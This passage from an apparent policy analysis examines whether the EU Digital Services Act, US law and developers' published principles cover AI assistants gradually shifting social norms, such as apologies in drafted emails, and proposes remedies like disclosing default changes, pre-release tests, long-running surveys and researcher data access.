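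It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. The decision rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Most people use ChatGPT through the ordinary chat, which doesn't necessarily search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI also has to assess, but that question is still open, so a request to draft a late reply may or may not be covered.

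Assistants built into other large services may come under the DSA through those services. The Commission has said that the DSA could cover AI models if a company builds them into a service the Commission has already designated, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The Commission has designated X (Peers, 2026), so the rules could apply to Grok's explanations of posts there. They would probably not apply to an assistant in a smaller company's email program.

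Even if the DSA covers an assistant, a shift in norms would still have to count as a systemic risk. These risks include harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, minors and well-being. Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased edits could affect freedom of expression and civic discourse, but they say researchers first have to establish the causal link, and they can't tell whether judges would then accept the effect as a systemic risk. The case for making OpenAI assess changes in apologies would be even harder to make, and would probably rest on well-being.

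### US law

No U.S. federal statute deals specifically with how AI assistants affect social norms. The closest general law is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Hurt feelings over an email would hardly count as substantial injury, and users can avoid the problem by adding an apology. The ban on deception could apply if a developer knew that an update had changed how its assistant wrote but told customers it hadn't.

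State AI laws in California and Texas would not apply to an accidental change in manners, because they deal with more serious or more deliberate harms. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (2025) requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime.

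A law that set which manners developers must promote would probably also face a First Amendment challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media platform's choices about which posts to display can be protected expression. A developer could argue the same about its assistant's style. A duty to report changes in defaults would be easier to defend, because the developer could still choose the defaults.

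### What developers have promised

Where no law applies, developers' published principles are the main standard to hold them to. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out relevant viewpoints. It also says that OpenAI won't allow its models to be used for manipulation at scale or to undermine human autonomy. These rules mainly cover intentional steering. An assistant that leaves apologies out of drafts because raters liked short ones has no agenda, so it could shift the norm for apologizing while complying with the Model Spec.

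Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models deals with scale more directly. Anthropic notes that Claude talks with so many people that it has an unusual kind of influence, and that consistent mistakes compound because all copies of a model share the same weights. It asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and of flattening the world's diversity. This guidance comes closer to the apology case because it treats uniformity as a concern even when each answer is reasonable.

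But a model that follows this advice has access only to the current conversation. Claude can offer one user a choice between two openings, but it can't detect that apologies are disappearing from millions of other drafts. Only the company can measure that change, and neither document commits its company to measuring what people come to expect of each other. Users can't enforce either document directly, though a regulator might treat it as deception if a company knowingly broke a promise.

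### Remedies and who could enforce them

Developers could publish changes to their defaults. For example, a developer might state in a release note that its assistant now apologizes in 20% of drafts of late replies, down from 80%. No company could list every changed habit, but it could report on a fixed set of situations, such as apologies, complaints, refusals and cancellations. Publication lets outsiders check for problems. Researchers traced Grok's bias on abortion to a single guideline in instructions that X had made public. But instructions don't reveal what a model learned in training, so developers would have to report what the assistant does. Business customers could already demand such notes in their contracts. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission could act against false ones.

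Tests before release would supply those figures. The developer could have the old and new models write the same 1,000 late replies, then count the apologies in each set. It could also check whether reading the new drafts changes what people expect of their colleagues. These tests would catch a sudden change in wording and perhaps an immediate change in expectations, but not the effect of two years of exposure. The AI Office can evaluate models and order corrections, but it could require these tests only if it treated such effects as a systemic risk. Government departments could require them sooner, as a condition of buying an assistant for their own staff.

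Only long-running surveys would show whether the norm had moved. A survey would need about 1,370 people each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65% in the share who think colleagues expect an apology. A national statistics office could afford that, and would have less of a stake in the result than a developer. The survey alone wouldn't show whether assistants had caused the fall. Nobody can currently force developers to pay for such surveys, so parliaments would have to fund them or pass a law that makes developers contribute.

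With access to company data, researchers could see how defaults and users' choices change together. Under the DSA, vetted researchers can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks, and AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using this right to investigate Google's AI summaries, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. From January 2027, researchers should be able to make similar requests to OpenAI. A separate right to publicly accessible data would be of little use to them, because conversations with an assistant are private. OpenAI could protect users by releasing counts instead of conversations, such as how often people add an apology to a draft before and after an update. The Commission can enforce access, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers public data.

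Machine-readable marks on AI text could help researchers tell how many messages come from an assistant. The AI Act now requires developers to build these marks into their systems' output. Gao reports that systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. OpenAI said it would extend its marking to text as standards matured. Heavy editing may remove the marks.

The other remedies reveal a shift, while public input can help determine whether people want it. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, compared their answers with the Model Spec and changed some of the Spec's rules. That is better than guessing, but the company chose the questions and was free to ignore the answers. It could make such surveys more binding by promising in advance to publish the results and explain why it rejected any recommendations. No regulator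 currently has clear authority to require this for everyday manners. Employees may have more power within a single workplace. If they have an elected works council, it could negotiate whether the email assistant apologizes by default and hold the employer to the agreement.
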